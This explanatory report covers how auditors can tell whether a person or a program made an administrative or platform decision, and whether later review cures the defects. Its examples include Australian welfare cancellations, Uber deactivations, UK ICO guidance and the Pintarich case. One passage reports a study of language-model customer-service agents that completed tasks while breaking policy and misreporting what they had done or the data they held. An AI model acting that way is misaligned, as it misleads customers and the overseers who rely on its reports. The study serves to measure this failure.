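# Auditing automated decisions made without human review, and whether later review cures their defects

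## What an audit of automated decisions has to establish

An automated decision is one that takes effect before a person who could change the result has considered the case. Government agencies use such decisions to cancel welfare payments, online platforms to suspend accounts, and software companies to release changes to their own code. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the narrower meaning familiar from European data protection law, which is a decision about a person, taken by technical means, without meaningful human involvement. The wider meaning suits an audit better because a code release can go wrong for the same reasons, though it may not concern any particular person.

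INTOSAI, the international organisation of state audit offices, defines auditing in its standard *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) as collecting and weighing evidence objectively to determine whether facts or information meet set criteria. For automated decisions, the criteria usually come from a statute, a contract or an organisation's own rules, and much of the evidence comes from logs. An organisation that discovers a fault after thousands of decisions have taken effect may have someone look through them and then treat the matter as closed. The auditor has to determine whether that review resolved the problem.

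### The decision chain

A decision chain has up to five stages. The input is the information about the case. A program uses the input to produce a recommendation, such as a score or a proposed action. The decision settles what will happen, and the effect is the resulting change, such as a stopped payment or a locked account. In later review, a person examines the decision after it has taken effect.

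Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or job-search tasks. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), when a person had repeated failures, an officer at the payments agency considered whether they had a reasonable excuse for the latest one. If the officer thought not, they recorded the failure and the computer system cancelled the payment at once. Until April 2022 this matched the statute, which said the agency "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so someone had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for instance when a person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. The agencies did not change the system or the officers' procedure, so payments were still cancelled without this step.

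The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) records that this led to 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between April 2022 and July 2024. Each cancellation cost the person four weeks of income support. An officer had considered the excuse in these cases, but nobody had considered the question that the amended law added.

Faults can also enter at the input, where they are easy to miss because every later step may run correctly on a bad file. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* describes a former Marine whom the US Department of Veterans Affairs refused compensation for most of his conditions. After a higher-level review, the department told him that it had made errors in collecting his medical evidence, and he eventually received payment for some of the rejected claims. The department's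 count of such errors rose from over 66,000 in the 2021 financial year to over 329,000 in 2026, while it expanded its use of a tool that gathers and summarises records. The department denies that the tool causes errors, and the correlation alone does not show whether it does.

A recommendation is supposed to leave the decision to someone else. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) advises designers to let a model propose an action but require something outside the model to authorise it. Calling an output a recommendation does not provide that authorisation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, relaying a report in The Guardian, describes a tool that "recommends" a funding package for older people who need care at home. Assessors enter the data but cannot change the result, even when they think it is clinically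 wrong. They can refer errors to the health department under a procedure announced in July, but the ombudsman doubted this was enough. Unless someone with the power to change the package reviews it before it takes effect, the recommendation determines the funding.

### Handing a decision to a machine

An automated subordinate is a program or AI agent to which a person, or another system, has handed a decision. AI agents are programs, today usually built on language models, that carry out tasks by operating other software. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation to such a system as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on a user's behalf. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation should also assign responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits. In practice, auditors will find cases that meet only the first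 definition. For example, a manager can change a setting to let a program cancel payments without anyone having decided who is responsible for the cancellations.

Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as something that can involve humans or machines on either side. A person may instruct an agent that instructs a second agent, and they warn that small misunderstandings can pass down such a chain when each agent relays the request without questioning it. They also distinguish tasks by how far someone can undo them. A person can discard a draft email but can't reverse a completed trade or, in many cases, restore a deleted database. When an action can't be undone, even a careful reviewer is limited in what they can do afterward.

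The subordinate usually works inside a deployment pipeline, the sequence of steps by which an organisation checks, approves and puts into effect a proposed action or software change. The term comes from software engineering, but a benefits office that runs a series of checks before it issues a suspension notice has a similar pipeline. One program may propose the action and another check it, so an auditor will often need to establish what each of several systems did.

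### A bad process and a bad result

A process defect is a departure from the steps, authority or considerations that a decision required, whether or not the result was wrong. Process and result can therefore fail separately. Take an office that must read a claimant's explanation before it stops a payment for a missed appointment:

| Process | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | An officer reads the explanation, finds that the claimant simply forgot, which the rules do not excuse, and stops the payment. |
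| Sound | Wrong | An officer reads a claim of illness and checks it with the clinic. The clinic has misfiled its record and denies the visit, so the officer stops the payment. |
| Defective | Right | A program stops the payment before anyone opens the explanation. The claimant had simply forgotten. |
| Defective | Wrong | A program stops the payment before anyone opens the explanation. The envelope contains proof of a hospital admission. |

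An audit that checks only results would miss the problem in the third row. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call its equivalent in AI agents "corrupt success". They ran three language models as customer-service agents on simulated airline and retail tasks, and counted a completed task as a success only if the agent also met six conditions. Four concerned procedure: whether the agent obeyed the policy, described the policy truthfully, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data accurately. The other two covered the customer's stated wishes and questions. Between 27% and 78% of completed tasks, depending on the model and the type of task, involved at least one violation. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking on completion alone (68% against 61%) but below it when the six conditions were added (16% against 27%).

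Those percentages call for caution because the customers were simulated and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. GPT-5 graded the transcripts and was also one of the three models tested, although Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. Their method also treats every violation as equally disqualifying, so misdescribing a refund rule counts as much as giving a forbidden refund. An audit can still use their method of scoring the outcome separately from the steps taken to reach it.

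The table depends on knowing the right outcome. Where the law gives officers discretion, as the Australian statute did after 2022, two conscientious officers might lawfully reach different results on the same file. If no one exercised that discretion, the process was defective, and the right outcome is unknown until someone exercises it.

### Gates and switches

Whether a human "was involved" is too loose a question for an audit. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead ask the causal question of whether the process could have produced a decision without this person. If it could not, the person has a constitutive role, which they compare to a gate. If the process reaches a decision by default and the person can only prevent, modify or override it, the role is corrective, which they compare to a switch.

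Two similar arrangements can fall on opposite sides of this line. An established scale of automation levels, which Baum and Laux discuss, places a computer that acts once a human approves next to one that acts unless a human vetoes it within a short time. The second is only one step higher in machine authority, but it is the only one that acts when the human doesn't respond.

A person can have a constitutive role in a decision without thinking about it. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, so a gate can also be a rubber stamp, meaning approval given without real consideration of the case. Such a decision is still automated because nobody considered the case, although the legal tests of human involvement vary. Kasneci and Kasneci use "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the time, evidence, expertise or authority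 to judge independently. Rubber-stamping and fictional oversight overlap but are not the same, because a reviewer who is able to judge independently can still approve a file unread. Kasneci and Kasneci's perspective piece does not estimate how common the problem is, but it warns that a recorded review may be poor evidence of control. An auditor can act on that warning by asking for more than the record of approval.

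The Australian system would not have cancelled the payment without an officer's entry, so the officer was a gate in the process as a whole. But no human took part in the last step, from recorded failure to cancellation. Baum and Laux accept that a person's role depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. An auditor should draw them around the question that the rules required someone to answer.

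It also matters whether review happens before or after a decision takes effect. Suppose two managers each spend Friday reading the week's cancellations. The first manager's office holds the cancellations until she has finished, so she can still stop any of them. The second manager's cancellations took effect on Monday. On Baum and Laux's account, his review can shape future decisions, for instance through a change of settings, but not the decisions already made.

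That describes a periodic log review well and an appeal less well. The former Marine's higher-level review did lead to payment on some of his claims. It is simplest to treat such an appeal as a second decision process, with the reviewer as the gate. The refusal still happened, and he went without the money in the meantime, but the appeal adds another decision with its own process to examine.

### An invented example and five questions

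In this fictional case, a public agency pays a monthly allowance and uses a deployment pipeline to suspend it when recipients appear to have broken the conditions. In one year the pipeline issues 12,000 suspensions, which all take effect immediately. The agency's rules require a check for unread explanations from the recipient before each suspension. An automated checker is supposed to do this, but because of a configuration error it skips the check in all 12,000 cases and marks each case as checked. Nobody yet knows how many recipients had sent an explanation. After the error is discovered, a manager signs off 5,000 of the suspensions in ten hours.

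The audit puts five questions to these facts, in this order:

1. Who decided? The pipeline issued the suspensions and the manager came afterwards, but the auditor still has to establish whether anyone considered a case before it took effect.
2. Was the delegation allowed? The agency may have had the power to suspend allowances without having the power to leave suspension, or the check before it, to a program.
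3. Did the defect matter? A material defect is a process defect that changed the outcome, or could have changed it under the test that applies. The skipped check is a process defect in every case; whether it is material may differ from case to case.
4. Was the later review real? The sign-offs show that the manager approved 5,000 suspensions. The auditor needs to know what the manager read and had the power to change.
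5. What did the review repair? A cure is the removal of a defect's legal or audit consequences by a later step, and the manager's approval may cure some consequences and leave others.

Asking the questions in this order saves work. If a person decided a case before the decision took effect, the second question mostly doesn't need answering for that case. There is also little point in asking what a review repaired before knowing whether the reviewer examined anything.

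Repaying people is separate from curing the defect in a decision. By 1 December 2025 the Australian department had examined the cancellations and made 651 recommendations for compensation, and the agencies had repaid 604 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman still found the remediation unfair, partly because people who wanted to claim further losses had to find old records of an error the government had made.

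### What an auditor or a court can conclude

Different examiners would reach different findings about the same 12,000 suspensions. INTOSAI defines a compliance audit as an assessment of whether activities and transactions comply in all material respects with the rules that govern them. A compliance auditor could report the skipped check as a breach without knowing whether any recipient was entitled to keep the allowance.

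A financial audit has the narrower aim of establishing whether the financial statements are free from material misstatement, whether due to fraud or error. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts, which is a different test from the one for a material defect in a decision. If the agency owes money to people it wrongly suspended and its accounts omit the debt, the financial auditor may have a misstatement to report. A skipped check that changed no payment does not change the accounts, though it may make the auditor trust the agency's controls less.

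Neither audit offers certainty. INTOSAI distinguishes two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and supports a positive statement that the subject does or does not comply. Under limited assurance, the auditor says only that nothing has come to light to suggest a breach. Auditors also do not normally decide individual cases. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the US tax inspectorate examined five high-impact AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service and found that two lacked a documented impact assessment and four lacked records of data quality testing. The inspectorate made two recommendations, both of which the agency accepted, but did not rule on any taxpayer's return. The Commonwealth Ombudsman went further and formed the opinion that the Australian agencies had acted contrary to law, but it too could only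 recommend what they should do about it.

Within its legal powers, a court can rule that a particular suspension was invalid, set it aside, and order the agency to decide again or to pay. It generally does so only for the cases that someone brings, so after a judgment for one recipient, the agency may still have to decide what to do about the other 11,999. INTOSAI notes that in some countries the state audit office is itself a court, whose judges have authority over the officials who must account for public money.

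## Finding out whether a person or a machine made the decision

An auditor learns more about who made a decision by following individual cases to the point where they ended than by asking the organisation, because organisations tend to describe the process they designed. The auditor first lists every point at which a case can end, then finds out when each outcome takes effect and who could have changed it before then.

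### Following a case to its end

Some cases end without anything that looks like a decision. An online application may expire because the applicant missed an upload deadline, or a program may send a claim to a queue that nobody works through. A process diagram usually shows approvals and refusals but may leave out these outcomes. The auditor can find them by matching every case that arrived in a given period to an outcome. If 10,000 applications arrived and the organisation has records of 3,000 approvals and 6,200 refusals, the other 800 are either still open or ended in a way the diagram does not show.

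A decision may take effect well before the organisation sends its letter. Suppose a program locks a customer's account at 2 a.m., and at 10 a.m. an employee reads the file and signs a letter closing the account. By then the customer has been without the account for eight hours. The lock and the closure are separate decisions, and the employee made at most the second. Auditors often need to treat temporary measures separately like this because an organisation may regard a suspension as only a step towards a decision.

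For the third step, the auditor needs evidence of what people could do and what they did. Permission settings show whether an employee could change the result or only add a comment to the file. Access logs show whether anyone opened the case before the decision took effect. The time between the program's proposal and that point limits how much they could have read.

Suppose the logs at the fictional agency with 12,000 suspensions show that no employee opened any of the files between the pipeline's proposal and the suspension. All 12,000 suspensions are then automated decisions. The manager's 5,000 sign-offs do not change this, because they came after the payments had stopped. The engineer who configured the pipeline and the official who approved it made choices that affected every recipient, but neither considered any individual recipient's case.

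### "Decision support" and other labels

In a study of automated recruitment tools, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), compared practice with organisations' common claim that their software only supports decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's resulting report, reports that the evidence indicated most of the employers studied were using the tools to make solely automated decisions, although they thought they were using them for decision support. The evidence came from over 30 employers who spoke to the regulator voluntarily, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026).

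The employers argued that hiring managers looked at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and then selected people by hand for the next stage. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Either a person approved these candidates' rejections without considering them, or no person was involved.

The study establishes that an employer can sincerely describe a tool as decision support and be wrong about it. It cannot show how common this is, because the employers were volunteers and the chapter uses words such as "most" and "frequently" without giving counts. The chapter also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely, but the survey came from a company that sells background checks.

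Official statistics that rely on organisations' own descriptions have the same weakness. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the effects of its new guidance, reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of the large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The regulator adds that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment study casts doubt on that inference, because employers there used the same kind of label and human involvement was often missing. The ICO document also cites research, again based on organisations' own accounts, in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight.

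The term "automated decision-making" varies in meaning. The ICO's assessment cites a Bank of England survey in which 55% of financial firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Many of the applications that were automated but not fully autonomous may have had enough human involvement to fall outside the legal definition.

Australian agencies disclosed very little about their use of automated decision-making. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a review by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which in October 2025 searched the published material of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so. Nine mentioned automated decision-making without confirming whether they used it, and ten did not mention it. Some of these 19 may have had nothing to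 disclose, since an agency can have the authority to automate without using it, but the reviewers found evidence elsewhere that two of them did automate decisions.

One regulatory agency stated publicly that it did not use AI without human oversight. According to the explanatory statement for one of its legislative instruments, the agency's online portal calculated fees automatically. Both statements could be true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI. An auditor who asks only about AI will miss simpler programs that also determine what people must pay. Commonwealth legislation often refers to automation as the use of a "computer program", so an auditor can search an agency's governing laws for that phrase and ask about each power the search finds.

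A decision can also be labelled as more automated than it is. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee for repeated lateness. A manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager made this decision, even though it depended on automated records.

### The legal tests

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour. The auditor needs to consider the article's exceptions only after establishing that the article covers the decision.

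The word "solely" is difficult to apply because almost every process involves a person somewhere. In draft guidance in March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority argued that human assessors must have real power to overrule the program and must use it when the case warrants it (PPC Land, 2026).

The decision may also have been made earlier in the process than the organisation believes. In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), which concerned a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to contract with the person. Even when a lender's employee formally refuses a loan, the score may have been the decision, so the auditor has to find out how often the lender departs from the score and what else the employee considers.

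In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. According to PPC Land, the new text would replace the individual right with conditions under which an organisation may automate a decision, and would state that it may do so even if a human could have made the decision. This was still a proposal in August 2026. As described, it would mainly change when organisations may automate decisions, and auditors would still need to establish whether a person or a machine decided.

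The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has already replaced Article 22 in the UK GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if it was taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A decision is "significant" if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant one. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so an auditor should check whether any such regulations apply.

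Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, so an audit covering the first quarter of 2026 has to sort its cases by date. The change affects the legal consequences of automation more than the question of who decided. UK law used to prohibit most solely automated decisions with significant effects, but now generally allows them with safeguards, including a right to obtain human intervention. The ICO maintains that a token gesture did not count as human involvement under the old article either.

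On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on how to tell whether involvement is meaningful. A human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

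The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision. Spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as human involvement either, because it happens long before the system handles any particular person's case. If an employee only enters the data and the system does the rest, the decision is still automated.

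The ICO's draft requires meaningful human involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO treats that as a decision without meaningful human involvement. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May 2026 and plans to withdraw the previous version only once the new one is final. Auditors can use the draft's questions now but should be wary of reporting a breach of it.

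UK law has a looser test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is "entirely automated" only if nobody had a chance to "accept, reject or influence" it during the process. Suppose a program will act in ten minutes unless an officer stops it, and the officer never looks at the screen. The decision is arguably not entirely automated under this test, because the officer had a chance to stop it, but it would be solely automated under the ICO's draft, because nobody assessed it. The same log can therefore lead to different legal answers, so an auditor should record the facts before applying either test.

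The ICO's draft also leaves out some outcomes that an audit should include. In the ICO's view, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. If a shop's payment terminal rejects a type of card that the shop has chosen not to accept, the ICO considers that a human made the decision in advance and the system applied it. That limit is reasonable for a law about personal data, but an audit should count the rejection as an automated decision because it took effect before anyone considered the case. A program can apply a simple rule wrongly, or apply it to someone whose circumstances the rule's author never considered.

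### Uber and Ola

Drivers have repeatedly challenged decisions made by software at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and the outcomes have depended heavily on evidence about human involvement. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court heard the case of four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)* reports Uber's explanation that software detected possible fraud, but two employees of its risk team both had to agree before an account was closed. The court accepted this and found that humans had intervened.

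EU Law Analysis (2021) discusses that finding alongside a rule of Dutch civil procedure about uncontested statements. The outcome may therefore have depended on what the drivers could dispute, and they had little means of knowing what two employees did inside Uber. An auditor with access to the company's records can check whether the employees opened the files and what they looked at.

On 14 April 2021, the same court reached the opposite conclusion in a separate case. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court treated the dismissals as solely automated decisions under Article 22(1) and ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week. The ruling was short, so it offers limited guidance on which decisions count as solely automated.

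The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 on three cases, two against Uber and one against Ola. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the decisions that met the legal test of automated decision-making: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating "fraud probability scores" and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. The drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind these decisions. The finding on deactivations departs from the ruling of March 2021, so a company's account of who takes the final step may prove wrong when examined more closely. The other decisions show that the auditor should list any step that changes a person's position along the way, as well as the points where a case ends. A driver's account can stay open while software repeatedly decides which rides they receive and at what price.

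The largest penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which then complained to the French regulator. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Its decision is dated 17 August and was published four days later.

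The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings and deactivated accounts without human involvement. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, while poor customer ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

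Drivers could not earn through the platform while their accounts were blocked, so even a temporary deactivation had a significant effect. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) identifies the provisions as Article 22 on automated decisions and Articles 13 and 14 on information.

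Uber disputes part of this. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also said it had never automated permanent deactivation decisions, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. Calling the suspensions brief does not deny that they were automatic, so the main factual dispute seems to be about the permanent deactivations for low ratings.

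Press reports of Uber's position differ slightly. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports the company as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which could imply that it once did. Reuters reports a flat denial. Neither report establishes what happened. The useful evidence would be a record, for each permanent deactivation, of who opened the driver's file before the account closed and whether that person could have kept the account open.

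Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and the other years in the authority's findings. PPC Land notes that the authority has not published its own count. A small number may be a good reason for a smaller fine, but it is irrelevant to whether a person or a program closed the accounts.

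According to the authority, Uber has since stopped the conduct and appealed. The findings, including the one about permanent deactivations, are therefore open to challenge.

### When a person sees only the shortlist

Hiring software is a harder case because a person takes part but reads only some of the applications. Suppose 400 people apply for a job. A program scores their answers and marks 40 green, 60 amber and 300 red. The hiring manager can open any application, but she reads only the green ones and 20 of the amber ones, then picks eight people to interview. When the vacancy closes, the system sends everyone else a rejection.

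| Applicants | What the manager did | Who decided whether they went forward |
|---|---|---|
| 40 green | Read every application and chose eight people | The manager |
| 20 amber | Read every application and chose nobody | The manager |
| 40 amber | Opened none | The program |
| 300 red | Opened none | The program |

The score alone determined that 340 of the applicants would not go forward, and nobody considered their applications. The manager might object that there was only one decision, whom to interview, and that she made it. She is a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, in the appointment as a whole, since nobody gets an interview unless she chooses them. But each applicant has a separate interest in whether they go forward.

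The ICO reaches the same conclusion about a manager who did more. In its case study, a manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections and that they were solely automated. Rejecting an application without opening it involves even less review, so that decision must be solely automated too. The ICO expects employers either to ensure meaningful human involvement for every candidate or to apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

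In this case, the program's assessment determined which applications the manager read, and a mistake in it would harm people she was unlikely to notice. Recruiters also skipped applications long before they had software. A manager with 400 paper forms might read the first 60 and throw away the rest. That would be a poor process, but no program would have evaluated the people she ignored.

Her ability to open the other 340 applications is not enough under the ICO's draft, which requires someone to review each decision and take the relevant information into account. It would matter more under the wording that applies to the intelligence services, which requires only an opportunity to influence the decision. If an outside company supplies the scores to an employer in the EU, and the employer draws strongly on them, the supplier may itself be taking an automated decision under *SCHUFA*.

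Suppose a job requires a driving licence, and a program rejects every applicant who says on the form that they don't have one. On the ICO's approach, the employer probably made that decision when it set the rule. If the program instead predicts from a CV whether someone will be a good driver, it is evaluating personal information and making the decision itself. The auditor should list both filters, since either can reject an applicant before anyone reads the application, and then apply the legal test to each.

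The shortlist can also lead an auditor to examine the wrong cases. An auditor who samples from the manager's interview notes will find that a person considered every case, because managers don't write notes on applications they haven't opened. The sample has to come from all 400 applications, 85% of which no person read.

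## Checking whether the decision could be left to a machine

After finding the decisions that a program made, the auditor checks whether the organisation had the authority to leave them to a program. This is separate from checking accuracy, because a program can calculate every penalty correctly even when the law doesn't allow it to impose them.

### The authority check

The auditor works through five steps for each type of decision:

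1. Find the power. The auditor needs the wording in force on the day of the decision, which may differ from the wording that the program's developers used.
2. Find its holder. A statute often gives a power to one office-holder, such as a minister or the head of a department.
3. Check the delegation. The law may not allow the holder to pass the power on, or the holder may have passed it only to certain staff or up to a certain amount.
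4. Check whether a program may exercise the power.
5. Look for a discretion, meaning a choice that remains open after someone has established the facts.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), decided by the Federal Court of Australia, concerned interest on unpaid tax. The Commissioner of Taxation had delegated his power to waive the interest to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer in Hobart had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The officer could have waived the whole amount at issue, about A$335,000, but he thought a more senior colleague had to approve any waiver above A$75,000. An auditor should therefore read the delegation itself, because the staff who use it may have misunderstood its limits.

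The fourth step needs its own evidence because permission to delegate to a colleague does not necessarily extend to software. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's legislation, says that a computer system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. It states this requirement for systems that make the decision, not for those that only recommend one or summarise the file. An agency that wrongly describes its program as decision support may therefore have failed to obtain the authority it needed. The Australian ombudsman's 2025 checklist also has agencies identify two authorities, one for the decision and one for automating it, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*.

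The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of Australian primary legislation that authorise automation. Some cover only specific decisions. Others cover every decision under an Act, or extend to administrative actions such as monitoring someone's conduct. Routine office work, such as allocating a minister's correspondence, needs no legislative authority.

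The difference between decisions and actions could matter to the fictional agency with 12,000 suspensions. If its statute allows a computer program to "make decisions", that probably covers the suspensions, but the check for unread explanations may be only a step towards a decision. The auditor should list the check separately and get legal advice on whether the agency could automate it.

Australia may eventually replace these scattered provisions with one framework. Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, reports that the government listed this among its AI safety priorities in July 2026. On 7 September, Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which proposes a mandatory framework. For now, auditors have to check the legislation behind each decision.

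### "Must" and "may"

A decision is easiest to automate when the rule leaves the decision-maker no choice. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a rule that requires an agency to approve a payment if the applicant is over 18. A program can take the applicant's age from identity documents and approve the payment.

Suppose Parliament changes "must" to "may". The agency still has no power to pay an applicant who is too young, but it can now pay or refuse one who is old enough, and someone has to choose. The old program cannot refuse, so it pays every adult. It still calculates ages correctly and would pass any test of that calculation.

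An auditor can look for this fault in the results as well as in the code. Suppose an agency had discretion in 1,000 cases and used its power in all of them. Officials may have considered each case and found that it deserved the same outcome, so the auditor should ask what could have made a case end differently. If the program had no other path, nobody exercised the discretion.

Searching a statute for "may" will not find every decision that requires judgement. A rule can require a penalty when someone has no reasonable excuse, and deciding what is reasonable takes judgement even though the penalty is compulsory. OPC gives other examples, such as whether a person is "fit and proper" to hold a licence or has made reasonable efforts. It advises agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for legislation to automate such decisions.

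Leaving a decision to a machine risks fettering a discretion, which means following a fixed rule when the law requires a decision on the merits of each case. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, suggest that a human official who unreflectively follows a program's prompt may also have fettered their discretion. The official may also have ignored a relevant factor that the program left out. When they wrote, the courts had not yet applied these principles to officials' excessive trust in computers.

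In guidance reproduced in its August 2025 report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman says the courts have not clearly decided whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to avoid automating discretions until they have independent external legal advice. A program can treat similar cases alike and reduce human bias, and an agency could write some of the relevant considerations into the code. But the agency could only include circumstances it had thought of, and one purpose of a discretion is to deal with unforeseen ones.

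It is safer for the program to establish the facts and for a person to make the choice. In the payment example, the program would confirm the applicant's age and an official would decide whether to pay. The official would still have to consider the case, or the discretion would again go unused.

### Treating a computer's output as an official's decision

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act, inserted in 2001, allows the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The law then treats those decisions as the Secretary's own through a deeming provision, a rule that gives something a legal status regardless of the facts. According to the Department of Social Services' *6.1.7 Steps in the social security review & appeals system*, a person can seek review of a computer-calculated payment rate as if the Secretary or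 a delegate had decided it.

OPC expects similar provisions in new laws that authorise automation. The law should make the holder of a specified position, usually a minister or the head of an agency, ultimately responsible for the decisions. British social security law instead allows a computer to make a decision in place of an officer, provided that an officer is responsible for operating the computer.

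Under either approach, the program may have decided the case without the responsible official's involvement. An auditor can identify that official from the statute, but only the case records can show whether anyone considered the decision.

*Pintarich* shows why legislatures enact such provisions. In November 2014 Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. After speaking to both men, an officer in Hobart entered some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the resulting letter without reading it.

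The letter said that the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this sum included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on the due date. In May 2016 the tax office made a formal decision to waive only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, and could not decide the matter again.

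All three appeal judges thought that the letter, read naturally, accepted the payment as settling the tax and interest in full, but Pintarich still lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to waive interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the waiver. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax, and did not think he had the authority to waive so much interest.

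Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" had to take account of computers that decide without human thought. He would have considered whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would understand the result as a decision. The officer had been handling Pintarich's request, had the authority to grant it and had deliberately sent the letter. Kerr compared this to signing a dictated letter without noticing a mistake in it. In his view, an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to its officer's private intentions.

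The majority accepted that people might see the outcome as unfair, but expected such cases to be rare. They added that an agency would usually need evidence that no one had reached the conclusion in its letter. Kerr doubted that the problem would stay rare as people and computers shared more of the work. His concern about reliance seems strong on these facts, because neither Pintarich nor the bank could have known that the officer had not read the letter.

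*Pintarich* leaves a risk for anyone who relies on an automated notice when no statute makes the output an official's decision, because the agency may later argue that nobody decided anything. The case does not establish that every automated output lacks legal effect. It concerned an officer's mistake with a template, and the majority acknowledged that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. Auditors should still check the authority for favourable outcomes as well as penalties, since people may borrow or spend money because of a favourable notice.

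### The Australian cancellations

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's first report on the Targeted Compliance Framework, published in August 2025, explains how the agencies kept their old process for more than two years after Parliament changed "must" to "may". Officers still judged only whether a person had a reasonable excuse, and left the rest of the decision to the system.

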